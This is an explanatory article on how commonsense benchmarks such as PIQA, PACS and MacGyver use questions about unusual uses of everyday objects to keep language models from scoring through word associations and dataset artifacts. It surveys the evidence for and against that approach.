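# Using unusual object uses to prevent shortcuts in commonsense benchmarks

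## What shortcuts are and why unusual object uses were tried

A commonsense benchmark is a fixed set of questions about everyday situations. Researchers use the number of questions an AI model answers correctly to measure how well it can work out things that most adults find too obvious to explain. Many of these benchmarks are multiple-choice so that a program can mark the answers. For example, *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of physical common sense, asks whether someone who has no brush should put on eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick. Anyone who has handled both objects knows the answer, but a random guess would also be right half the time.

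A language model can choose a cotton swab over a toothpick for eyeshadow without knowing which is soft and which is pointed. The beauty advice in its training text probably mentions cotton swabs near eyeshadow far more often than toothpicks, and the model could answer from that pairing alone. It could also use differences in wording, since the question writer may phrase wrong answers a little differently from right ones. Either shortcut raises the score and makes it less informative than readers think. One remedy is to ask about unusual uses of familiar objects, where familiar word pairings are less likely to give the answer away.

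### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that lets a model answer test questions correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure, but that fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its present form when it argued that many separate failures of neural networks were cases of a single problem.

Their simplest demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. They trained a small network to tell the two apart, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to go by location. At least three rules would have passed the original test: going by shape, going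 by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Adding more test pictures of the same sort would not have shown which rule the network had learned.

Benchmark builders face the same difficulty because they usually collect one pool of data and split it at random into a training part and a test part, so any accidental regularity in the pool appears in both. To find out which rule a model follows, a tester needs cases where the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend tests that differ systematically from the training data. They also adapt a maxim from animal psychology, that one should never credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result. They give the example of rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. The maxim is a default for interpreting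 scores. A particular model may still have the ability, and Geirhos and colleagues say that neural networks may acquire such abilities.

### Learned associations and dataset artifacts

Shortcuts on commonsense questions have two main sources. One is the learned association, a link that a model learns between words or ideas that often occur together in its training text. In the standard example, a model is asked what to use on a nail and can choose the hammer just because it links "hammer" with "nail".

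This shortcut relies on a true association. Knowing that hammers drive nails is itself common sense, and it is reasonable for a person to rely on it. The problem shows only when the association leads to the wrong answer. If the hammer in the question is an inflatable toy and there is a stone next to it, a model that still chooses the hammer has not considered what the object can do. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same pattern in image recognition. Cows mostly stand on grass, so networks that relied on the grass identified cows on grassland but missed them on a beach.

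The other source is the dataset artifact, an accidental clue to the right answer that comes from how people wrote or collected the questions. In the Story Cloze task, an early commonsense test, the model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) recount in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that another team got the best result of the time with a simple classifier that ignored the story and relied on the writing style of the two endings. This worked because people had written the wrong endings in a recognisable style, a pattern specific to those questions and unrelated to how stories or events usually turn out.

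Poliak and colleagues make much the same distinction. They accept that a model may legitimately answer from background knowledge about the world, but they are less willing to accept answers based on statistical irregularities in the data. So whether a learned association counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark's makers say they are measuring, although a dataset artifact is a shortcut whatever they say.

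The two problems call for different remedies. Questions about unusual uses address learned associations, because the writer chooses a situation in which the usual pairing is absent or points to the wrong option. Adversarial filtering addresses dataset artifacts, which *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes as unintended correlations between input and output. The builders use a model to identify questions or answer options that are easy for it, then remove or replace them. PIQA combines unusual uses with a filtering algorithm called AFLite. Neither remedy reliably fixes the other problem. A wrong answer about an odd use for a shower curtain can still be written in a telltale style, and a model may still be able to answer questions about hammers and nails by association even if they contain no stylistic clues.

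### The half-input findings of 2018

Much of the worry about artifacts came from a related task, natural language inference. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the second, called the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The largest collection at the time, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), had about 550,000 pairs. To make it, researchers paid online workers to read an image caption and write one hypothesis of each type.

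In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave an off-the-shelf text classifier only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis. This should have made the task nearly impossible, but the classifier chose the correct label for 67% of the SNLI test set. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, the classifier scored between 52% and 54%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

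The clues came from the habits of workers who had many sentences to write. To contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for them, and words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. When writing a sentence that might or might not be true, workers often added a purpose, such as providing for her family, and these sentences were also longer. Sentences that followed from the caption tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have contributed to this, because their worked example changed two dogs in a field to animals outdoors, and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most closely tied to the label for sentences that follow from the caption.

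A clue in the data does not prove that models given both sentences use it, so Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into easy questions, which the classifier that saw only one sentence got right, and hard questions, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. This is good evidence that its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability, but it doesn't show exactly by how much, because some easy questions can be answered with legitimate knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal.

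Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten inference datasets in the same year. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label, and on one it also beat the best published result of any system, 86.6% to 80.6%. On the other four, it did no better than the baseline. They found no consistent relationship between how a dataset was made and how strong its clues were, although the largest relative gains came where people had written the hypotheses. Many commonsense benchmarks also have wrong answers written by people, and the equivalent check for them is an answer-only test, which shows the model the options without the question.

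These results are old and came from classifiers that were tiny by present standards, but the clues persist in newer datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that inference datasets written by language models also contain hypothesis-only clues, so replacing human question writers with a machine does not solve the problem. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on the human-written ones, which suggests that language models share some writing patterns.

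### Affordances, prototypical uses and reporting bias

The idea of trying odd uses of household objects comes from thinking about learned associations, and explaining it requires three more terms.

An affordance is an action that an object's physical properties make possible. The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, coined the noun for what an environment offers an animal, and insisted that an affordance depends on both the environment and the animal. For example, a human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. One object usually has many affordances. Gibson's example is a stone, which can serve as a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob, whatever people call it.

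The prototypical use of an object is the one people think of first, such as driving nails with a hammer. An unusual use is any other use that works. The distinction comes from people's habits rather than from physics, since a hammer holds down a stack of paper as reliably as it drives a nail.

Reporting bias is people's tendency to leave obvious facts unsaid, which makes those facts underrepresented in text. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in roughly a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, but "breathed" only about 725,000 times. Writers mentioned people's heads about 400 times as often as their spleens. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to speakers leaving out what a listener can already infer and preferring to say what is interesting. For example, people are more likely to mention a pencil's color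 if it is blue than if it is yellow. Text still conveys some ordinary facts indirectly. A sentence about forgetting the money to buy groceries implies that money is used to buy things.

Models trained on text reduce this distortion in some ways and worsen it in others. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared the scores that three language models gave to human actions with real frequencies from published statistics. The models gave some weight even to actions rarely mentioned in text, and they estimated a few common ones, such as eating and blinking, better than raw word counts did. But they exaggerated rare events such as dying so much that their estimates were less accurate overall than the word counts. On a measure of divergence where zero is a perfect match, the counts scored 2.94 and the models scored between 3.08 and 3.77.

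In writing about the physical world, people are most likely to leave out the commonsense facts that connect an object's properties with its uses. They write that somebody poured coffee into a cup without adding that the cup could hold liquid. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, tested whether language models had learned such connections anyway. They asked models to judge whether an object goes with a use (boots and wearing), and separately whether a use goes with a property (plugging something in and needing electricity). They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.

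On the task relating objects to uses, Google's BERT scored 0.88 and a human expert scored 0.80. On the task relating uses to properties, BERT averaged 0.25 per property and the expert averaged 0.67. Forbes and colleagues concluded that such models "only learn associations that are explicitly written down". The scores are less decisive than this conclusion suggests. When all the use-and-property judgments are pooled, BERT scores 0.37 and the expert 0.40, and the human figures rest on 50 sampled judgments per task. The object-and-use task was also easy. A baseline that ignored the object and gave each use its most common answer scored 0.82. The task's correct answers were the actions that came first to annotators' minds, so BERT succeeded there largely on prototypical uses.

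### The argument for unusual uses

If models are good at linking objects with their prototypical uses, and worse at reasoning from properties, then a test of physical common sense should ask for something that the object's name does not bring to mind. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Text mostly records the prototypical uses of objects.
2. A model that only recalls its training text will therefore lack the unusual use.
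3. A person who has never come across the unusual use can still work it out from the object's physical properties.
4. So a right answer about an unusual use is evidence that the model worked it out too.

In one PIQA question, for example, the goal is to add feet to a coaster, and the right answer is to cut four slices from a glue stick and glue them on. Few people have done this, but a reader can picture the result and see that the coaster would stand. RoBERTa, the strongest of the three models Bisk and colleagues tested, chose the other option, a board under the coaster with zip ties around it.

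The claim about what text records is the part of the argument most open to challenge. According to Gordon and Van Durme, people write about surprising things, and a clever use for a glue stick is surprising. If somebody has posted the tip online, a model may only need to recall it. People cannot always work out the answer either. Bisk and colleagues found that some of the models' supposed mistakes were correct, which took a web search to confirm. A right answer also does not necessarily show that a model worked it out, because a telltale phrase in the wrong option, or some other association that happens to favour the right one, could lead to the same answer.

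## Collecting questions about unusual uses

Benchmark builders need people to think of unusual uses for objects, but people mostly don't do this unprompted. Bisk and colleagues began by asking annotators, the paid online workers who wrote PIQA's questions, for any task and a tool to do it with. The answers repeatedly involved kitchen tools (forks and knives) and garage tools (hammers and drills). Annotators rarely considered the hundreds of other things in their homes, such as sidewalk chalk or a shower curtain.

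Bisk and colleagues attribute the annotators' answers to reporting bias. The term fits only loosely, since the annotators named the obvious tool instead of leaving it out. Benchmark questions built from such answers would mostly be about prototypical uses.

### Writing a PIQA question

To solve this, Bisk and colleagues showed each annotator a page from instructables.com, where hobbyists post illustrated instructions for everything from cooking to car repair. Projects on the site are rare but not strange. For example, few people have made a backpack out of duct tape, but the materials are familiar and nobody would be surprised that a hobbyist had tried. The pages came from six categories: costume, outside, craft, home, food and workshop.

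The annotator glanced at the page, which might explain how to make three products from one sock, and thought of two tasks it brought to mind. For each task, the annotator wrote a goal, a solution and a "trick", a similar answer that would not work. The instructions encouraged clever solutions and warned against summarising the page, using terms that only the page's readers would know, and writing silly tricks, such as cooking with motor oil. Bisk and colleagues wanted two tasks per page so that one would probably come from late in the project, where the writer has to state what is already in place.

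One finished question reads, in substance:

- **Goal:** make an outdoor pillow.
- **Solution:** blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band.
- **Trick:** blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band.

A reader who pictures both objects sees that only the bag will swell into something soft. But this item still allows a shortcut, even though the use is unusual. People often blow into bags and tie them, while hardly anyone ties a tin can, so a model could pick the bag without using any information about pillows.

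Other questions put the unusual use in both options. One asks how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. In both answers the person presses the bottle against the yolk, but in one they squeeze it first and then let go, which creates suction, and in the other they just keep pushing. The question is a good test of whether a model understands suction, but the model does not have to work out that a bottle can lift a yolk, because the goal already mentions the bottle.

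Before they could write questions, annotators had to sort well-formed pairs of goals and solutions from vague ones and get more than 80% right. Other annotators then checked the finished questions, using a button that highlighted where the two options differed. Bisk and colleagues removed questions on which the checkers disagreed. This often removed correct questions that required expert knowledge, such as special woodworking terms. It may also have removed some unusual uses that would work but that a checker could not picture, which would leave a larger share of familiar uses in the collection. Bisk and colleagues do not say how many questions they removed at this stage.

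After further filtering with AFLite, PIQA had over 16,000 training questions, about 2,000 for development and about 3,000 for testing. Goals average 7.8 words and solutions 21.3. In roughly 60% of questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. Correct and incorrect solutions have nearly the same distribution of lengths, and their vocabularies overlap by at least 85% for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

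These figures make it unlikely that a model could succeed by counting words or looking for a few telltale terms. But they describe the whole collection, and in a given question one option can still be more believable by itself than the other, as with the tin can. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that a model which scored 86.4% on PIQA still scored 77.1% without seeing the goals.

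### The scores of 2019

Bisk and colleagues trained three language models on PIQA and tested them on the held-out questions, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa scored 77.1%, OpenAI's first GPT model 69.2% and BERT 66.8%. BERT came last partly because the filter had used BERT to decide which questions were too easy, so its lower score is weak evidence that it knew less about objects than GPT did. On the development questions, a majority vote among annotators who had done well on the qualification test scored 94.9%, about 16 points above RoBERTa's 79.2% on the same questions.

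To find out which concepts caused errors, Bisk and colleagues looked at questions whose options differ by a single word. RoBERTa was right 90% of the time when that word was "spoon", 75% when it was "water" and 66% when it was "freeze". On pairs such as "before" and "after", or "top" and "bottom", it scored little better than chance. The training set had about 300 questions whose options differed by "water", so a shortage of examples does not explain the result for that word.

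Bisk and colleagues argue that a spoon has few properties that matter. A fork, a knife or a toothpick usually cannot replace it, because they are sharp or have prongs. Water has many uses, and question writers had replaced it with milk, alcohol and other household liquids, often with disastrous results. This explanation is plausible, and the comparison is the closest the paper comes to measuring how affordances affect difficulty. But it compares a versatile substance with a narrow tool. A question about water can concern an ordinary use, such as rinsing something, so the 15-point difference is not evidence about unusual uses.

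### The comparison that PIQA lacks

The direct evidence that unusual uses are harder consists of a few sample questions from Bisk and colleagues. In two that RoBERTa answered correctly, the right answers were to go to a professional to have your ears pierced and to protect a muffin pan with paper liners, which they note are prototypical. RoBERTa got two others wrong, one about the coaster with feet cut from a glue stick and one about removing a strawberry's stem by pushing a drinking straw through the fruit.

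The strawberry question is weak support for the conclusion that new combinations of common objects challenge models such as RoBERTa. Both of its options use the straw, and they differ only in whether the straw enters from the top or the bottom, a distinction RoBERTa generally failed to make. The coaster question is therefore the only printed error that depends on an unusual use of an object. The conclusion may well be right, but one example cannot establish it.

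Bisk and colleagues could have tested whether unusual uses prevent shortcuts by labelling each question as usual or unusual and scoring the two groups separately. They could also have collected one batch of questions with the instructables pages and another without, then checked which was harder and which had more leftover clues. They had already tried free prompts, but they report only their impression that prototypical tools dominated the answers. They give no count of the objects in those answers, so that first attempt can't be compared with the word frequencies in the finished benchmark, where a few common words still account for much of the text.

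This is normal practice. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, observe that builders usually try out their instructions in small pilots and rarely discuss the findings in print. Their own study shows what a proper comparison involves. They randomly assigned annotators to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a short passage, and collected around 1,500 questions from each:

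- Some annotators simply wrote questions.
- Some also had to explain what made each question difficult.
- Some went through several rounds of training, with feedback from other annotators.
- Some went through the same rounds with feedback from experts.

Expert feedback helped, but having writers explain their answers did not. On questions that every human checker answered alike, RoBERTa trailed people by 13.9 points when the writers had trained with experts, compared with 7.0 points when they had only written questions. Restricting the comparison to unanimous questions matters because people also did worse on the expert-trained set as a whole, so some of its extra difficulty was probably ambiguity. The answers in the expert-trained set were also the hardest to guess without seeing the question. These questions cost $3.76 each, against $1.75 for the simplest method. The study did not examine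 object uses, but a benchmark builder could test an Instructables prompt in the same way. At 1,500 questions per group, the cost would be a few thousand dollars.

### How many PIQA questions concern unusual uses

PIQA does not label its questions by type of use, and many are plainly ordinary, such as whether to put the beef into or onto a hard taco shell. For *Can Your Model Separate Yolks with a Water Bottle?*, Tezcan, Sanli and colleagues (2025) searched PIQA for scenes in which somebody repurposes an object, which they wanted for testing programs that generate video. They started with more than 17,000 goals and correct solutions and kept 383, or about 2%, which gives a rough idea of how common unusual uses are in PIQA.

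The 2% figure for PIQA reflects several filters, so the share of pairs that concern unusual uses may be higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first answered yes or no to whether each pair showed an object in a secondary use. It then turned the remaining pairs into descriptions of short clips, and skipped those that a viewer could not see happening in under ten seconds. An unusual use that involves an hour of drying, for instance, would have been skipped because it takes too long. Two of the four reviewing authors checked each candidate for visibility, tool use and physical common sense. Tezcan and colleagues do not report how many pairs passed the first question alone.

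The selection includes unusual uses, such as a shoe that serves as a cup holder in a car and a slice of bread that picks up broken glass, but also some ordinary ones, such as a meat mallet that flattens meat and a spoon that stirs flour into water. Even so, the first step of this procedure offers a low-effort way to run the comparison that PIQA lacks. A benchmark builder could have a model label every question, have people correct a sample of the labels, and report accuracy for each group. Any difference in accuracy would need careful interpretation, because questions about unusual uses may also be longer or have less similar options.

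### Getting unusual pairings without inventive writers

PIQA relies on annotators to think of unusual uses. *PACS* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adopted PIQA's reasoning about less prototypical uses but generated the pairings mechanically. In this benchmark, a model receives video clips with sound of two objects and chooses the object that better answers a question. Annotators wrote 1,377 questions about 242 pairs of objects. Yu and colleagues then randomly assigned the questions to 2,047 other pairs. More annotators either rejected each match as irrelevant or answered the question. One resulting question was whether a person who absolutely had to tie up their hair should use a plastic straw or a piece of paper. Probably nobody would have thought of that question from scratch, but people can answer it. A question entered the benchmark only if three answers agreed.

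A model that saw and heard the objects without the question scored 51.9%, barely above the 50.4% for always giving the more common answer. This is encouraging, because the options are recordings and no question writer could have worded them oddly. But a model of the same kind scored only 55.0% with the question included, so it was poor at the task and might have missed clues that a better model would find. The best model Yu and colleagues tested scored 70.1% with everything available, and people scored 96.3%. Like PIQA's builders, they give no separate scores for usual and unusual pairings.

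More recent work in PIQA's format has used different writers. The questions in *Global PIQA* (2025), which covers more than 100 languages, came from over 350 researchers, who received co-authorship in return. The researchers worked in 146 groups, 29 of which drew on material such as recipe blogs, do-it-yourself pages and how-to books. The organisers asked for two options that were as similar as possible and for wrong answers that were not absurd. Sixteen groups had language models draft questions but had to discard most of them. The two groups that kept count retained 14.6% and 22.0%.

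The guidelines for *Global PIQA* also asked for questions whose answers an average native speaker would probably know. This suits a benchmark of local everyday knowledge, but it conflicts with collecting unusual uses, which most readers should not already know. Benchmark builders who want unusual uses have to ask for them explicitly.

### Open answers in MacGyver

Each of these benchmarks includes the right answer among two or more options. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) gives no options. Each of its 1,683 problems describes a goal and the available objects, and the model or person has to write a solution or explain why none exists. In one problem, somebody in a hotel room wants to heat leftover pizza without a microwave. The objects include an iron, socks, a coffee mug, an electric kettle, foil and a hairdryer, and the iron must not touch the pizza. Wrapping the pizza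 in foil and ironing it would work, and so would holding the foil parcel over steam from the kettle.

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the problems in three rounds:

1. It produced a plain problem for one of more than 50 places and activities, such as camping or doing laundry.
2. It added details about the objects that ruled out the existing solution.
3. It added objects that the solution probably did not need.

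Three people then judged whether each problem was solvable and whether an efficient solution required using an object in a way it was not designed for. They found 1,306 problems solvable and 377 unsolvable. Of the solvable problems, 1,073 (82%) required an unconventional use. For the reference solutions, Tian and colleagues accepted GPT-4's answer if all three checkers approved it and otherwise had a person write one.

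Unlike PIQA's builders, they measured what their method added. They gave GPT-4 all three versions of 200 problems, and the share of its answers that would work fell from 75.9% to 66.9% when new details blocked the easy solution, then to 63.3% when extra objects were added. So blocking the easy solution makes a problem harder, at least for the model that wrote it, though part of the drop may come from the problems being longer and having more conditions to track. The 233 solvable problems that need only conventional uses would have allowed a more direct test, but the main results pool them with the rest.

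For the main comparison, Tian and colleagues used 323 problems and recruited 252 people in Britain to solve them. Human graders put each answer into one of six categories. Three counted as correct: an efficient solution, a less efficient one that worked, and a correct explanation of why the problem was unsolvable. The other three were partly wrong answers, mostly wrong answers, and mistakes about whether the problem could be solved. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one answer per problem.

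| | Efficient solution | Less efficient solution | Correctly unsolvable | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, chosen at random | 27.6 | 27.6 | 9.9 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 | 24.8 | 35.5 | 2.1 | 62.4 |
| Claude 2 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 16.5 | 52.7 |

Five other models scored between 35.5% and 42.0%. All of them are several generations old, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. People beat GPT-4 only because they were better at recognising impossible problems. GPT-4 produced working solutions to 60.3% of the problems, compared with 55.2% for a randomly chosen person. Tian and colleagues suggest that people were held back by functional fixedness, the tendency to see a familiar object only in its usual role.

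This is a problem for the argument for asking about unusual uses, which assumes that people can work them out. A single person often could not, but when Tian and colleagues took the best of several human answers to each problem, the score rose to 98.8%, so at least one person nearly always solved it. Benchmark builders should therefore report individual scores as well as group scores. Otherwise, a model's failure on a question may look like a lack of common sense when many people would fail too.

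### What is gained and lost without answer options

The clearest gain from having models write their own answers is that there are no wrong options to give the right one away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was right 83% of the time. Requiring written answers also prevents a model from scoring 50% by guessing.

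Open answers also show how a model went wrong, whereas a two-option question records only that it chose the wrong option. Tian and colleagues read 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions and found that 42.4% used a tool in a way that was physically impossible or that the tool did not allow, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. Another 16.9% relied on unavailable objects.

The drawback is that somebody has to decide whether each answer works. Tian and colleagues tried two standard automatic measures, which compare an answer's wording with reference solutions, but their correlations with human judgement were only 0.07 and 0.12. They therefore relied on human graders, which was slow and expensive. A grader who had not thought of the quickest solution might rate a slower one as efficient, so for solvable problems they used the lowest of three ratings.

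Language models can now do some of this grading, but they do it best when given a correct answer. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with reliable marking on mathematics questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Comparing against a reference works only when a question is specific enough to have one right answer, apart from differences in wording. The hotel pizza problem has at least two, and a grader given only the foil-and-iron solution might mark the steam solution wrong. Chandak and colleagues suggest giving the grader a list of correct answers. This would help, but nobody can list every workable use of a kettle in advance, and the most inventive answers are the most likely to be missing. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade answers to 100 MacGyver problems and concluded that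 relying on such judges makes creativity hard to measure rigorously.

Even without answer options, a model can still rely on learned associations. GPT-4 did better than people on problems about gardening, farming and fishing, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the specialised knowledge in its training text. In one problem, it suggested a garlic spray against aphids, while the human participants were stumped. Spraying flowers with garlic is unusual to someone who has only cooked with it, but GPT-4 could have learned the whole answer from a gardening website.

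## Choosing wrong answers that a learned association favours

Even when a question asks about an unusual use, the wrong option can make it easy to answer by association, as with PIQA's trash bag and tin can. Suppose the task is to drive in a nail without a hammer, and the options are a stone and a pillow. Stones appear alongside pounding in text far more often than pillows do, so a model that relies on such associations will choose the stone. If the benchmark builder replaces the pillow with a sheet of sandpaper, the associations probably favour the wrong option, since sandpaper and nails both come up in writing about carpentry. The model then needs some information about weight and hardness to answer correctly.

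On a two-option test, a solver that relies only on association is right whenever association favours the right option, and half the time when it favours neither. If association favours the right option in 60% of questions, the wrong option in 20% and neither in 20%, the solver scores 70% without considering what any object can do.

In PIQA, annotators choose the one-word "tricks" that make an answer wrong. Psychologists have controlled the wrong answers more deliberately, in experiments with about 20 questions each. Some experiments matched the options for relatedness, while others added one or several wrong options that go with the usual tool.

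### Matching the options for relatedness

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, aimed to show that people understand sentences by working out what objects allow them to do, and that word-use statistics cannot explain this. They wrote 18 short scenarios with three endings each. In one scenario, Erik wades barefoot in a lake, then dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. The shirt and towel would work, but the glasses would not.

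Glenberg and Robertson measured association with Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a program that gives each word a list of a few hundred numbers based on the documents it occurs in. The cosine of the angle between two lists is close to 1 for words that occur in similar documents and close to 0 for unrelated words. They compared the main word of each action with the three objects. The average cosine was 0.06 for the unusual object that worked, 0.06 for the object that did not, and 0.25 for the usual object. So on average, LSA did not distinguish unusual objects that worked, such as the shirt, from objects that did not, such as the glasses.

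People had no such difficulty. Twenty-four students rated how sensible each sentence was, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Half did this before a second task and half after it. The two groups gave average ratings of 4.3 and 4.8 to the unusual objects that worked, 1.3 and 1.2 to those that did not, and 6.1 and 6.5 to the usual objects. Relatedness also did not predict which of the workable unusual uses people found more sensible.

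Even when the averages are equal, the right option in a given pair can score higher than the wrong one. In one scenario, Mike has to protect his face from an icy wind. "Face" had a cosine of 0.06 with "newspaper", which works, and 0.03 with "matchbook", which does not. In another, Marissa improvises a pillow by filling an old sweater with leaves (0.08) or water (0.06). A solver that always chose the option with the higher cosine would get both right. The differences are tiny, and a comparison of whole sentences favoured the matchbook, so this is no reason to dismiss the experiment. But a benchmark builder who uses the method should count how often the right option scores higher, as well as comparing averages.

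Another possible flaw is that the unworkable objects were less sensible in general. A second experiment addressed this by using every object as both a workable and an unworkable choice. For example, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. It makes sense for her to reach up with a broom to get gum off a ceiling tile, or to kneel down to scrape beer stains off a floor tile. Either action makes little sense if the tiles are swapped. A solver that always favours floor tiles gains nothing, because they are the right choice exactly half the time.

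Even these answers are wrong only in ordinary circumstances. Glenberg and Robertson point out that Kate could kneel to scrape a ceiling tile if it had fallen, and that Erik could dry his feet with his glasses if he was clowning around in a giant pair made of sponge. Question writers need to rule out such readings, or rely on readers to assume that nothing strange has happened.

### Language models on the same scenarios

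LSA was a simple model, and a better one might find differences between shirts and glasses that LSA missed. In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) therefore tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 on the 18 scenarios. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as either of the others.

The main measure was surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3, and less likely words have higher values. If a model has learned that shirts can dry feet and glasses cannot, "glasses" should have a higher surprisal than "shirt".

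GPT-3's surprisal was significantly higher for the unworkable objects than for the workable ones. None of the measures from BERT or RoBERTa showed such a difference. Some of them did differ between the towel and the shirt, as expected of a model that follows association. GPT-3 showed no significant difference between those two. Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may use deeper cues than relatedness.

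The BERT results also indicate that the matching still worked fairly well after 22 years. The BERT measure closest to LSA's distinguished usual from unusual objects but did not distinguish workable unusual objects from unworkable ones. With only 18 scenarios, the comparison could have missed a small difference.

Jones and colleagues then tested whether the models could account for human judgements. They collected usable ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one version of a scenario and so could not compare the shirt with the glasses. The students still rated the workable objects as much more sensible. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 34% for whether the object was workable.

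GPT-3 therefore captured only part of what influenced people, but these figures are not test scores. The students judged whether a sentence made sense, while GPT-3 only supplied the probabilities of words, and a sensible word can be improbable when many others would fit. A benchmark would count the scenarios in which GPT-3 gave the workable object a higher probability, but Jones and colleagues report only average differences.

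### A wrong answer that goes with the missing tool

When the options are matched, a solver that follows association ends up guessing. A builder can make it fail outright by including a wrong option with a stronger association than the right one. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, did this with three-option questions about replacing a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, a participant could choose:

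- a ruler, which goes with a compass but, as the researchers saw it, would not help
- a teapot with a round bottom, which a person could trace around
- a stove, which is irrelevant

They also asked which of the three objects goes best with a compass, for which the right answer is the ruler. This checks whether the model links rulers with compasses. If it doesn't, it has no association to overcome when it chooses the teapot.

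The participants were 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. The children watched animations of the scenarios, while the models received text. Yiu and colleagues ran every question with the options in all six orders because the order sometimes changed a model's answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers. Guessing would score 33% on either task.

| | Which object goes with the usual tool | Which object could replace it |
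|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

The lowest score, 8.9% by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, is the most informative. A model that knew nothing about teapots or circles should still score about 33% by guessing, so something led text-davinci-003 away from the right answers. Association is the obvious candidate. If the options had been matched, the model might have scored close to chance, and nobody could have told whether it was following association or choosing at random.

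The evidence would be stronger if Yiu and colleagues had reported how often each model chose the ruler and how often the stove. They gave one point for the workable object and none for any other response, so an answer that named no option would also have lowered the score. The model was also not especially good at the association task. Benchmark builders can show whether wrong answers favour the associated object by publishing the share of answers that went to each wrong option.

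GPT-4 did much better, and its score is hard to explain by association, because it recognised that the ruler goes with the compass about as often as adults did, yet usually chose the workable object when the task called for one. It scored clearly below adults. Its 9-point gap with the children may be due to chance, since it is less than twice the gap's standard error, based on the errors Yiu and colleagues report.

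### Several associated wrong answers

In *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) made the task harder by adding another associated object. They wrote 20 new questions with four options each. One is how to keep warm without a jacket. The options are curtains, which would work; boxer shorts and an umbrella, which are included because people associate them with a jacket; and a bowl, which is irrelevant.

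In a comparison of 100 people in Britain with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the people chose the intended object 85.8% of the time. Averaged over all the settings tested, GPT-4o scored 74.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 38.7%. Guessing would score 25%.

Those averages come mostly from runs in which the models could only name an object. In other runs, Gjerde and colleagues told the models to evaluate each object separately before choosing. This raised GPT-4o's score by about 12 points to 85.0%, level with people, and GPT-3.5's by about 9 points. They had preregistered a prediction that GPT-4o would not differ from people, which held only when the model could write out an assessment first. Comparing people with the model under that condition seems fairer, since the human participants could also think about each object before answering.

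The written assessments also suggest why GPT-3.5 did badly. One question asks for a replacement for a glass to carry water, and the workable option is a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose the cap in 10% of runs and GPT-4o in 100%. In one run GPT-3.5 rejected the cap because it is meant to keep water out. That assessment included the relevant property, that the material is waterproof, but missed that an upturned cap would keep water in. GPT-4o described the cap as a flexible pouch.

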